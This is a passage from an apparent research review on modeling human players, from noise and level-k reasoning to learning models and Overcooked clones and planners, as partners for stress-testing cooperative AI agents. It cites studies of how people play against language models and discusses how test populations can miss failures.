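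Differences in noise between games matter for a test because a change in precision can greatly alter how often people err. Suppose a person picks the better of two actions 90 percent of the time in an easy game. If the precision falls by half and the payoffs stay the same, the quantal response formula gives 75 percent, so errors become two and a half times as common. A designer who fitted the noise in an easy kitchen and reused it in a hard one would underestimate how often the agent must handle a partner's mistake.

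To find out what makes a game hard, the team predicted the fitted noise from features of the payoff table, using a regression method that drops features that add little to the prediction. The resulting complexity index has seven features. According to the preprint, choices were noisier when a player's highest possible payoff exceeded the other player's (weight 0.85), when the player's own payoffs varied more (0.40), when it took more steps of reasoning to reach a stable choice (0.38), and when the player's highest payoff was larger (0.30). They were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff (−0.80). Asymmetry between the two players' payoffs had a small negative weight (−0.09).

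The seventh feature, with a weight of 0.28, is excess dissimilarity, which measures how much a player has to trade off. If one action pays *a* or *b*, depending on the other player, and the alternative pays *c* or *d*, then

dissimilarity = |*a* − *c*|/2 + |*b* − *d*|/2 − |(*a* + *b*)/2 − (*c* + *d*)/2|.

The dissimilarity is zero when one action is at least as good as the other in both cases, because the player then faces no trade-off. In the stag hunt, stag yields 4 or 0 and hare yields 3 either way, so the dissimilarity is 1/2 + 3/2 − 1 = 1.

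The team then ran a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, who also rated how certain they were of each choice. People took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less certain of their choices (0.24). Both correlations are reliable but weak, each accounting for about 5 percent of the variation between games. The index explains a third of the variation in fitted noise. It can help a designer order tasks by difficulty, but it cannot replace measuring how noisy people are in a particular task.

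The fitted models remained accurate in this second experiment. When the team fitted them to the first set of games and tested them on the second, the squared error of the noisy level-1 model was 0.0203, compared with 0.0218 on held-out games in the first experiment. The error of the most flexible behavioral model fell from 0.0096 to 0.0081. This is good evidence that the models transfer to new people and new payoffs, but the two experiments were very similar. The same program generated the games, the same website supplied the participants, and the stakes were again a few cents. The neural networks inside the better models also take exactly eight payoffs as input, so nobody can apply them unchanged to a game with three actions or to a more complex task such as a simulated kitchen.

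The stag hunt shows how a regularity can mislead in a new game. One of its equilibria gives both hunters their highest payoff, which lowers the noise the index would predict. With less noise, simulated level-1 hunters would choose hare even more consistently. But people may find the game easy precisely because they see that stag is best for both. Fudenberg and Liang found the same regularity but attributed it to a different parameter, τ, the mean depth of reasoning in their Poisson hierarchy. The best value of τ varied by game and was high when one action was an obvious choice or one outcome had especially high payoffs. Their model has no noise in its choices, so it can represent more consistent behavior only as deeper reasoning. Both studies found that people are more predictable in some games than in others, but neither established why.

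### Differences between games and differences between people

Zhu and colleagues note that they modeled how behavior varies between games, not between people. They fitted every model to the share of people who chose each action in a game. A model's completeness would therefore be the same whether everyone errs one time in five or one person in five errs every time.

A stress test can give opposite results with these two populations. For example, an agent might fail only when its partner makes five mistakes in a row. In the first population, any given five choices in a row are all mistakes about once in 3,000 cases. In the second, this happens with one partner in five. A tester who built the first population when real users resembled the second would probably dismiss the failure as very rare, even though it affects a fifth of users.

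The 97 percent model leaves this problem unsolved. It describes a mixture of players at levels 0 to 3, but it recalculates the mixture for each game from the payoffs and does not specify which level each simulated person should have in the next game. A designer could draw a new level for each person in every game, which would produce people without lasting habits, or rank people once and keep the order, so that the deepest reasoner in one game is also the deepest in the next. The data could help decide between these, since every participant made 20 choices, but the published analysis averages over participants. High completeness is thus evidence of fit and of some transfer, but not of coverage.

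### New questions and new people

The advantage of simple economic models in new settings depends on what is new. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* used lottery valuations from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Within a single group, the two machine-learning algorithms beat the standard economic models in 38 of 44 cases, but only slightly. Cumulative prospect theory, a model with four parameters for attitudes to money and probability, had an error on average 6 percent larger than that of a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees.

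The researchers then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided the method's error on the second group by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to that group. For the middle 90 percent of pairs of groups, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in favorable cases, but the forest did much worse in unfavorable ones. This gap narrowed when the researchers fitted both methods to three groups instead of one.

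One of the papers had tested people in 30 countries on almost the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers repeated the exercise with these groups alone, the transfer errors of the different methods were nearly identical. The economic models therefore had an advantage with new lotteries, but not when only the people were new. The researchers illustrate the reason with an invented example in which the data contain one lottery, an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. A decision tree learns to predict 3 for every lottery, while an economic model learns a degree of risk aversion. For a new lottery that pays 20 with a probability of one tenth and 10 otherwise, the tree still predicts 3, and the economic model predicts a little under 11.

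If the same holds for games, a designer who wants to test an agent with new people in a familiar kitchen has no reason to prefer a reasoning model to a clone. A reasoning model may have an advantage in a new kitchen, where the model has to extrapolate, but its structure helps only to the extent that it is right. A level-1 model that predicts hare in a new version of the stag hunt could be as wrong as a decision tree that predicts 3 for a lottery that pays at least 10, but the error would be harder to notice because hare looks like a reasonable prediction.

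### One person in two families of games

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, had the same people play two families of games and estimated each person's depth of reasoning, or level, in each family. The estimates from the two families were not correlated, and which of two people had the higher level in one family did not predict which would have the higher level in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict the estimated levels either. These results give a designer reason to doubt that simulated people should keep the levels measured in a short laboratory game in every other task.

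People's levels were fairly consistent from game to game within one family but not within the other. If a person's level in the second family changes from one game to the next, the estimate for that family is unlikely to correlate with anything, including the level in the first family. The main result, a lack of correlation between the two families, may therefore mean that strategic ability does not carry over between games, or that the second family gave no usable measure of it. Either way, a designer cannot take a person's level from one task and use it in another.

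Georganas and colleagues concluded that the use of level-k reasoning varies by game, which makes prediction difficult. Some theorists have replied that this variation is to be expected if people partly choose how deeply to reason. They may make the effort to think another step ahead only when the stakes justify it and they expect the other player to think that far too. A person who makes a level-1 choice may therefore be capable of much deeper reasoning. On this account, a person's ability could still be stable across games, but that offers little help in building partners, because the designer would also need to know how hard each person finds it to think ahead and what that person believes about others. Both may vary from person to person, which also makes the theory hard to test by comparing levels across games.

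The consistent family of games suggests that people may keep their levels within one type of task, even if they change them between tasks. A designer could then estimate levels for a single task from people who play several rounds of it, and check whether levels estimated from the first half of the rounds predict behavior in the second. If they don't, simulated partners with fixed levels would be more consistent than real people.

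### Focal points and reasoning as a team

Zhu and colleagues called the actions A and B and randomly swapped the rows and columns of their tables, so only the payoffs could guide a choice. In many shared tasks, people also coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. The two main explanations for this are cognitive hierarchy and team reasoning. In a cognitive hierarchy, some people are drawn to an option without thinking about it, and others choose it because they expect those people to. In team reasoning, each person works out which rule would work best if both followed it, then follows it.

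The two explanations can predict different choices. Suppose two cooks have to meet at one of three counters. Two are wooden and look exactly alike, and the third is steel. Cooks who don't think about it go to each wooden counter 45 percent of the time and to the steel one 10 percent. A level-1 cook therefore picks a wooden counter at random, and so do cooks at every higher level, so two of them meet half the time. Team reasoners both go to the steel counter, because they notice that the rule "go to the counter that is different" always brings them together.

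An agent that always goes to the steel counter would meet every team reasoner, one in ten level-0 cooks and no cooks at higher levels. An agent that goes to a wooden counter would meet half of the cooks at level 1 and above but no team reasoners. A test with hierarchy partners would therefore favor the second agent, even if most real people were team reasoners.

Experiments have not clearly favored one explanation of how people coordinate. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments on one-shot coordination games to compare the explanations. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy. Drawing partly on questionnaires, the researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision. A designer therefore cannot assume that an account that fits people in one coordination task will fit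 them in the next.

A simpler account is that people choose the best response to a partner who picks at random. This often predicts the same choice as team reasoning. If two players earn 10 each when both choose X, 1 each when both choose Y and nothing otherwise, then X is best both for a team and for someone whose partner picks at random. In *Focal points revisited* (2017), Bardsley and Ule designed games in which the two accounts predict different choices, and the results were inconsistent with a best response to random play. This counts against models based on level-1 players who assume random partners, including the one that reached 82 percent completeness, but not against a hierarchy with a more realistic level 0.

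The accounts also make different predictions in the stag hunt, where a team reasoner hunts stag and a level-1 player hunts hare. With payoffs in dollars, the best model in the earlier comparison predicted that 16 percent of people would hunt stag. If some people are team reasoners and the rest behave as this model predicts, the agent that always hunts stag is right to do so once team reasoners make up just over 70 percent of the population. Hierarchy models fitted only to payoffs cannot show whether the share of team reasoners in a given task is closer to 5 or to 90 percent.

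### Opponents known to be machines

Participants in all of these data sets knew or assumed they were playing against other people. Users of a cooperative agent usually know it is a machine, and this can change how they play. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3. In this game, deeper reasoning leads to lower numbers, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Every student played once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

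The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. A player who expects two opponents to choose 50 has to choose about 29 to hit the target, and one who reasons a step further and expects them to choose 29 has to choose about 16. So the average fell by less than half a step of reasoning. Most of the drop came from a few students who switched to zero, which 4.2 percent chose against people and 15.3 percent chose against the language models. Among students who never chose zero, the difference was only marginally significant. Adding a small group of players who expect the language models to reason all the way to equilibrium would therefore represent the change better than slightly raising everyone's depth of reasoning.

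The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Every student faced the language models after the human opponents, so some may have understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the one used in the comparison. Within those sessions, the averages differed by 4.1 points, which could be chance, and the difference in how often they chose zero (16.7 against 5.6 percent) was again only marginally significant. Barak and Costa-Gomes report that students with high strategic ability were more likely to choose zero against the models, but they count 12 such students in one place and 17 in the statistical test.

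Of the eleven students who chose zero, six explained that the language models would reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate in sharing the prize. Both models chose 50. The students' wrong predictions didn't hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, but in a coordination game a false belief about the agent could ruin the result. A tester therefore has to model what people expect of the agent as well as what the agent does. Those expectations may also have changed since the students played in April 2024, because people now have experience with far more capable systems.

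The effect may depend more on what people believe about their partner than on whether the partner is a machine. In *Interacting with Man or Machine*, Bayer and Renou (2024) gave people an interactive reasoning task with either a human or an AI partner. People reasoned much better with other humans on easy versions and better with the AI on hard ones. Bayer and Renou then paired people with human experts and found that the differences came from knowing that the partner reasons correctly, not from its being a machine. If this holds more widely, a designer could model the effect by changing only what simulated people believe about their partner. This is easy in models of reasoning because they represent beliefs separately, whereas in a clone the human partner's influence is mixed in with everything else.

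Beliefs explain only part of how people treat an AI partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people played such games once, without communication. People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. The difference was therefore in what they wanted. This effect should matter less in a task like Overcooked, where both players receive the same score and neither can gain by exploiting the other.

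Anwar and Georgalos ran an experiment in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Without communication, people cooperated with GPT-5.2, a language model, in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat beforehand raised this to 84 percent. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. That difference was borderline statistically significant and was no longer detectable in the last three games. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have cooperated more than 49 percent of the time with a human partner they could not chat with.

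The strategies differed more than the overall cooperation rates. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. 40 percent of players facing a person used it, and none of those facing the AI did. Against the AI, 40 percent cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 percent against a person. These strategies are hard to tell apart because players had few defections to react to. If the difference is real, partners fitted to games between people would punish an agent's defections more often than actual users do.

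### What to carry over and what to estimate again

For a new task, designers can keep the general form of the model, in which people respond noisily and with some risk aversion to their beliefs about the other player. This form predicted the choices of a new group of people in 500 new games as well as it had predicted held-out games in the first experiment. Designers can also keep the depth of reasoning low, since a model limited to two steps did almost as well as one that adjusted the depth to each game.

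The amount of noise and the differences between people both need new estimates for a new task. Noise varies with the difficulty of the game, and the complexity index captures only part of that variation. A designer should have the same people play the new task several times to find out whether mistakes are concentrated in a few of them or spread over everyone. If there is no time for this, it is safer to test the agent with both kinds of population and look closely at any failure that appears with only one.

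The setting affects what people do without thinking, which options stand out to them and whether they reason as a team. Data from even a hundred people who each play the new task once can be enough to estimate the share choosing a particular action to within about 10 percentage points. Asking people what others will do may also help. Fudenberg and Liang paid participants to pick the action they thought most others would choose, and in most cases these guesses predicted play better than the Poisson hierarchy did. But the distribution of guesses differed significantly from that of actual choices, so this method is better for finding the most common choice than for finding rare ones.

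Modeling people's beliefs about their partner also requires new data from people who know they are dealing with an AI. Designers can collect this data before the agent is finished. In the guessing game, a description of their opponents led students to change their choices before they had seen either language model make a move. A designer can therefore describe the planned agent to people, ask what they expect it to do, and record their first choice.

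## Partners who learn during repeated play

Models fitted to one-shot games describe a person's first choice. People who deal with an agent repeatedly also learn from its past actions. A test partner with a fixed policy, whose choice probabilities never change, leaves this learning out.

Tests with fixed partners can favor an agent that does much worse with people who adjust. In the dropped-call example, the two sides reconnect only if one redials while the other waits. Suppose an agent switches between redialing and waiting after every failed attempt. With a partner who always redials or always waits, it fails at most once. But if the partner also has a 90% chance of switching after each failure, both will probably switch together and fail again, so a first failure starts a run that averages ten. If the agent instead has a 50% chance of switching after each failure, the run averages two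 with either kind of partner. This second agent does slightly worse than the first with fixed partners but much better with the partner who switches.

Fixed partners can also make a failure look worse than it is. After a dropped call, an agent that always redials will never reconnect with a simulated partner who also always redials, but most people would try waiting after a few attempts.

### Experience-weighted attraction

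Economists have long had two accounts of how people learn in games. In one, people repeat whatever has paid them well. In the other, they use the other player's past moves to predict the next one and choose accordingly. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two. Their model gives every action *a* a score, called its attraction *A*(*a*), and keeps a measure *N* of accumulated experience. After each round, both change:

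*N*′ = ρ × *N* + 1

*A*′(*a*) = (φ × *N* × *A*(*a*) + *w*(*a*) × *u*(*a*)) / *N*′

Here *u*(*a*) is the payoff that action *a* earned, or would have earned, against the other player's actual move. The weight *w*(*a*) is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for all the others. An action's new attraction is its old attraction, somewhat reduced, plus its latest payoff, which counts only in part if the player didn't choose that action. The player then chooses by the quantal response formula, with attractions in place of expected payoffs.

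With δ = 0, people learn only from the payoffs of the actions they took, and with δ = 1 they give equal weight to what the other actions would have earned. Learning with δ = 1 amounts to forming beliefs from the other player's past moves. The two decay rates, φ and ρ, determine whether payoffs add up over time (ρ = 0) or are averaged (ρ = φ). In three data sets, Camerer and Ho estimated δ at about 0.5 and φ at about 1, but ρ ranged from 0 to φ.

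That range matters for the agent that always hunts stag. When its partner hunts hare, hare gains 3 and stag gains 2, half of the 4 the partner would have earned from stag. When the partner hunts stag, stag gains 4 and hare gains 1.5. With φ = 1, ρ = 0, a precision λ of 1, and no initial preference, partners who happen to start with stag nearly always settle on it, but only about 35 percent of those who start with hare eventually settle on stag. A third of all partners therefore settle on hare, even though they began identical and the agent cooperated every time. If ρ is 1 instead, every partner ends up hunting stag about 89 percent of the time. The estimates from other games allow both outcomes.

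*Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) describes a similar sensitivity in a learning model of people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies. Small differences in how often individuals cooperated could lead to opposite long-run behavior. The paper suggests measuring each person's initial tendency to cooperate and speed of learning before the game starts, which a designer could do with a short warm-up task.

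### Partners who teach

Learners of this kind react to the past and do not consider that the other player is learning too. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, added players who account for this learning by forecasting what the learners will do and best responding to the forecast. Some of these players look only one round ahead, while others plan over many rounds and may accept a loss now to change what the learners do later, which the paper calls teaching. The extended model described and predicted play better than the original in number-guessing games and in repeated trust games.

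In a repeated stag hunt, a person who hunts stag while the agent still hunts hare loses 3 points per round, then gains 1 point per round once the agent switches to stag. Over 40 rounds, the person comes out ahead only if the agent switches in fewer than ten. An agent that needs twelve rounds would leave every such teacher with a net loss. Testing with partners who look only one round ahead would never reveal this, since they would not try to teach an agent that hunts hare.

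These models have many parameters, which must be estimated again for each new task. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, replaced all but one of them with functions of the player's experience. In tests on seven games, this version predicted behavior in new games as well as the full model did. Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, use it to model short-term players whom a long-term player can teach.

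### Rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots

A computer search can also look for a learning rule without starting from an economist's formula. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Players scored 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Seven bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats their own last move, in 90 percent of rounds. The other eight used patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, then played the move that beats it.

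In the search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a short program with up to ten adjustable numbers, and the system scored each version on its simplicity and how well it predicted people's choices. The team then compared the best program with three other models on held-out games. Nash play, which gives each move a probability of one third, was by far the least accurate. An experience-weighted attraction model predicted choices better than Nash play, and the best program did significantly better than both. It did about as well as a recurrent neural network, a flexible model that carries information forward from earlier rounds.

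The comparison may be unfair to experience-weighted attraction. The team's version included sophisticated players and learned separately for each of the 81 possible combinations of moves in the last two rounds. In a game of 300 rounds, each combination comes up fewer than four times on average, so the model has little data to learn from.

For a closer look, the team chose the simplest program whose likelihood score was within 0.005 of the best. It keeps a value for each move, which depends on the player's own previous move and on how often the opponent has recently played rock, paper and scissors. Values fade over time, and good and bad surprises change them at different rates. The program also has a bias toward repeating a move. (The paper describes this as a bias toward the last move, but the published code applies it to the one before.)

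This program never updates the value of a move that the player didn't make. In experience-weighted attraction terms, its δ is 0, compared with about 0.5 in the older estimates. The difference could matter a lot to a cooperative agent, because a partner with δ = 0 who keeps hunting hare never raises its value for stag, however often the agent hunts stag.

The programs the search found for four language models do learn from moves not made. Three of the four also track the opponent in more detail than the human program, which records only how often each move occurs. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash record how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses the previous two moves. These three models, among the most advanced in late 2025, won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the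 fixed bots. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, tracked only simple frequencies and got worse as the game went on. A test partner built on one of the stronger models would detect regularities in an agent's play that most people miss.

None of the programs, including the human one, allows for an opponent who is modeling the player in return. For people, the instructions may partly explain this, since the experimenters told them that the bot's strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to try to teach it. The game is also pure conflict, so players gain by being unpredictable, while partners in a shared task usually gain by being easy to predict.

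The human program has two further weaknesses as a test partner. The team fitted one set of numbers to everyone, so the program describes an average player and covers little of the range of human play. The team also compared the program's win rates with people's by replaying recorded games, asking the program for one move at a time and then continuing with the person's real move. A test partner has to continue from its own moves, so small errors can build up, as they do with clones.

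### Predicting cooperation before anyone plays

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) used their model to simulate entire laboratory sessions from the first round on, without using any choices from the sessions they were predicting. The data came from 17 papers and covered 161 sessions, 2,612 people and 232,298 choices. People played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, or matches, each with a randomly chosen partner. After every round, the match continued with a fixed probability.

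On the paper's scale, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. A lone defector earns 1 + *g*, and a lone cooperator loses *l*. In the model, experience changes only how a player opens a match:

P(open with cooperation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × Δ + *e*)))

Δ = continuation probability − (*g* + *l*) / (1 + *g* + *l*)

Δ measures how rewarding cooperation is when a player is unsure of the partner. If a player expects half of all partners to always defect and the other half to cooperate until someone defects, Δ is zero when both strategies would serve that player equally well. The experience term *e* starts at zero. After each match, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff to *e* if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts that amount if the player opened with defection. After the first round of a match, simulated players respond only to the previous round.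 They cooperate 99.5 percent of the time after mutual cooperation, 1.2 percent after mutual defection, and 35.5 percent if only one player cooperated.

For example, let *g* and *l* be 2 and the continuation probability 0.8, so that Δ is 0. A new player cooperates in the first round 43 percent of the time. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the player cooperates in the first round of the next match 66 percent of the time. If the player instead defects against a cooperator in the first round, and both players defect in the next four, the figure is only 31 percent.

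The table shows each method's root-mean-square error, in percentage points, when predicting a session's average cooperation rate. For the second column, the researchers sorted the experiments into five groups by how favorable they were to cooperation and predicted each group from the other four. For the third, they estimated the models on the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of other sessions.

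| Method | New sessions | New kinds of game | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 23 | 30 | 26 |
| Regression on Δ alone | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Machine learning did as well as the learning model on new sessions of familiar games, but the learning model did better when the task changed, as the economic models of lottery choice did. The table shows the best machine learning method in each column, which was different each time, so a designer who had to choose one in advance could have done much worse than the table suggests. For example, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the best of these methods on second halves but missed by 21 points on new kinds of game.

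All of the simulated people follow the same rule, but luck in early matches was enough to make their behavior diverge. Adding a second type of player hardly improved the predictions. In games where Δ was positive but no more than 0.15, average cooperation in the middle 90 percent of sessions ranged from 15 to 70 percent in the real data and from 21 to 65 percent in the simulations. The model did less well at the bottom of the range. In games where cooperation was possible in equilibrium but Δ was not positive, the real range started at 3 percent and the simulated one at 10 percent. A stress test that relied on this model would include too few of the least cooperative groups.

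The same luck makes a single simulated session a poor test. For one of the games, the researchers repeatedly simulated a session of 10,000 matches among 14 players. In the middle 90 percent of runs, the final cooperation rate ranged from 0 to 79 percent. A tester who ran only one such session with an agent among the players could credit the agent for cooperation that came from a lucky start.

These simulated people learn from one match to the next, with a new partner each time, but they do not learn about a particular partner during a match the way someone who uses the same agent every day would. The data also come from people playing people. Chat experiments with GPT-5.2 suggest that people may forgive an AI's defections more readily than a person's, so the 35.5 percent is the first number to re-estimate.

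### How much play an agent needs to see

All these models make detailed assumptions about how people learn. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) work out what an agent can achieve when only two general assumptions are made about its partners. Two players repeatedly play a game in which each has *n* actions and knows only their own payoffs. The first assumption, consistency, is that a player's average payoff is nearly as high as the best single action would have earned, whatever the partner does. The second, compatibility, is that any two members of the population do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

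An agent that knows only this much may still fail, because the members may share a private code. Suppose they use their first *k* moves to signal their payoffs. An agent that doesn't know the code may never find out what its partner wants. If each player has *n* actions, there are *n*^(2*k*) possible openings, and in the worst case the agent must have seen nearly all of them. With three actions and a four-round code there are 6,561 openings, and with six actions there are nearly 1.7 million.

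Both assumptions are necessary. Members that are compatible but not consistent may punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game, so the agent has to imitate them perfectly. If members are consistent but not compatible, they may do badly even with one another, and the agent cannot learn to do better from any amount of recorded play.

When both hold, the agent can imitate a member during the opening and then commit to a strategy. It picks one where the partner's best reply gives the partner an average payoff at least as high as in the play so far. A consistent partner will eventually earn about as much as that best reply would. The amount of recorded play needed then grows exponentially with the length of the opening instead of the whole game. This is far less data, but the guarantee is still impractical. With three actions and a four-round opening, the paper's formula requires well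 over a hundred million recorded games to guarantee an imitation error below 10 percent. For imitation throughout a 300-round game, the required number of games has more than 280 digits.

Real populations should need far less data, because their conventions are not arbitrary codes. The prisoner's dilemma model needed only 161 sessions because it assumes that people respond to most histories in the same few ways. Still, the theory is a reason to record the openings of many games rather than a few long games. The prisoner's dilemma data also support this, because the outcome of the first round predicted cooperation in the rest of the match so well that adding the game's payoffs and length explained less than one percentage point more of the variation.

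Consistency is the more doubtful assumption about people. In the stag hunt above, the third of learners who settle on hare give up a point in every round from then on. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, people won less often against the two hardest bots than they would have by choosing at random. An agent that commits to a good strategy and waits for such partners to adjust could wait indefinitely, so a test population should include some partners who stop exploring too early.

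### From three actions to a shared task

The prisoner's dilemma has two actions and rock-paper-scissors has three, and each round ends once both players have moved. In a shared-kitchen game, a cook makes hundreds of small moves, few of which earn a reward on their own. Learning a separate attraction for each move in each situation would take far longer than a game lasts.

One way around this is to let the partner learn which division of labor to use and leave the individual steps to a fixed policy. A simulated cook could have one attraction for "I fetch and you serve" and another for the reverse, and update both after each soup. The prisoner's dilemma results lend this some support, since predictions did not improve when Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder let simulated players also learn how to react later in a match. But the designer would have to decide which divisions of labor people consider.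 If δ is above zero, the designer would also need to know what people think the other arrangement would have earned. A cook has to guess this, because it can't be worked out from the rules as it can in rock-paper-scissors.

The learning speed of 0.182 does not carry over either, because, like the precision λ, it depends on the unit of payoff. A designer would have to estimate the speed from people who play several games with an agent, or try a wide range of speeds.

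A tester who tries a range of learning speeds can include zero, which switches learning off. If the agent fails with a partner who learns but succeeds with the same partner when learning is off, the tester has found a failure that tests with fixed partners would have missed. Watching a few people play repeatedly from the same starting point would then show whether their learning leads to the same failure.

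## Simulated cooks in Overcooked

In the version of Overcooked that researchers use, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each timestep, a cook can step in one of four directions, stay still or use whatever is in front of them. A typical game lasts 400 timesteps, or about a minute. A pair can divide the work in many ways, and each cook has to guess what the other will do next.

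Carroll, Shah and colleagues built this version to find out whether agents trained in self-play can cooperate with people (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Their five kitchens cause different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they collide unless they go around the loop in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, and neither can make a soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a shorter route for some jobs than for others. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

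### Self-play agents with clones and with people

The team recorded pairs of people playing in each kitchen and used separate sets of games to make two clones, one as a training partner and the other as a test partner. To estimate the best possible score with the test clone, the team also trained an agent directly with it. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the test clone they fell far short of this best score and struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. An agent trained with the training clone came much closer to the best score.

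Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent beat the agents trained without human data in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than it had been with the clone, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. The clone's behavior never changes, so the test with the clone probably exaggerated the loss.

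Other failures came from conventions that the person didn't share. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it would wait for the person to serve a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, it stuck to one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

### A few minutes of play per clone

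The clones are trained on very little data. Carroll and colleagues kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, each about three minutes long, which is less than an hour of play per kitchen. Zhang and colleagues were still using these recordings in 2026. They set aside three games in Forced Coordination and five in each of the other kitchens to make a test clone that was independent of the training data.

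Five games involve at most ten people. If one person in fifty has a habit that makes an agent fail, a group of ten has about an 18 percent chance of including such a person. Even if it did, the clone would blend that person's choices with everyone else's.

The recordings also leave out the weakest pairs, because Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which two people scored less than one could have scored alone. Some of those players may not have been paying attention, but an agent will meet inattentive people too. The clones also sometimes repeated the same move forever, so the team made them act at random after three timesteps in the same position. As a result, a tester who sees a clone wander off can't tell whether a person would have done the same.

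### Variety in place of human data

In 2021, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* challenged the view that an agent needs to practice with models of people. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with self-play partners from many separate runs, which have different conventions, and with saved versions from earlier in each partner's training, which are less skilled cooks. The agent scored significantly higher with people it had never met than one trained with a clone, and people strongly preferred it. Carroll and colleagues had already allowed that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

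Partners that work well in training can still be unsuitable for testing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so partners trained only to score points never make it. A person who dislikes onions might make it anyway. When a person did, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled the soups. Testing with more partners trained only to score points would miss this failure, because none of them would use tomatoes.

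Self-play finds only some of the conventions people use, even when those people only want points. In a trial with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looked at situations in Coordination Ring where different conventions call for different moves. The convention found by ordinary self-play matched people best in only half of these situations.

### A partner who plans

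The closest thing in Overcooked to a partner based on a model of reasoning is the planner that Knott and colleagues built. At every timestep, the planner lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot, picks one and moves toward it. Ten settings control its behavior. Four of them affect the choice of job:

- how often it simply takes the most urgent job instead of working out the best plan for both cooks;
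- how many jobs ahead it looks when it plans for both;
- how often it allows for what the other cook seems to be doing, judging by what that cook is carrying or could pick up;
- how often it keeps its current goal instead of planning again.

The other six affect movement: how often the planner pauses, whether it also pauses after finishing a step, whether it steps aside after a collision, whether it accounts for the other cook when choosing a path, how noisy its path is, and how often it acts at random. The path noise follows the quantal response formula, so long detours are rarer than short ones. Random pauses are a rough substitute for human reaction time, which researchers have modeled more directly in a shared landing task.

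These settings differ from the ones in economists' models. The planner can look four jobs ahead without considering what the other cook expects, so doing this differs from reasoning at level 4. When it works out the best plan for both cooks, it is closer to a team reasoner than to any level-k player. No setting came from a laboratory game, so the study does not test whether parameters from such games apply in a kitchen.

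Knott and colleagues first fitted all ten settings to recorded games between people. For a single planner, they used the best-fitting values. For a population, they drew many sets of values from the fitted distribution, but the resulting cooks were too similar. So they started from the fitted values, chose more varied ones by hand, and played with the cooks to check whether the cooks still seemed human. For another population, they picked the values at random.

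The fitted cooks were probably alike because the fit assumed one set of values for everyone's games. The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average person, so it narrows as data accumulate, however much people differ. To reproduce those differences, a designer would have to estimate each person's settings and model how they vary. Choosing values by hand restores the variety but leaves out how common each type of cook is. If an agent fails with a cook who never steps aside, the designer doesn't know whether this will affect a tenth of users or almost none.

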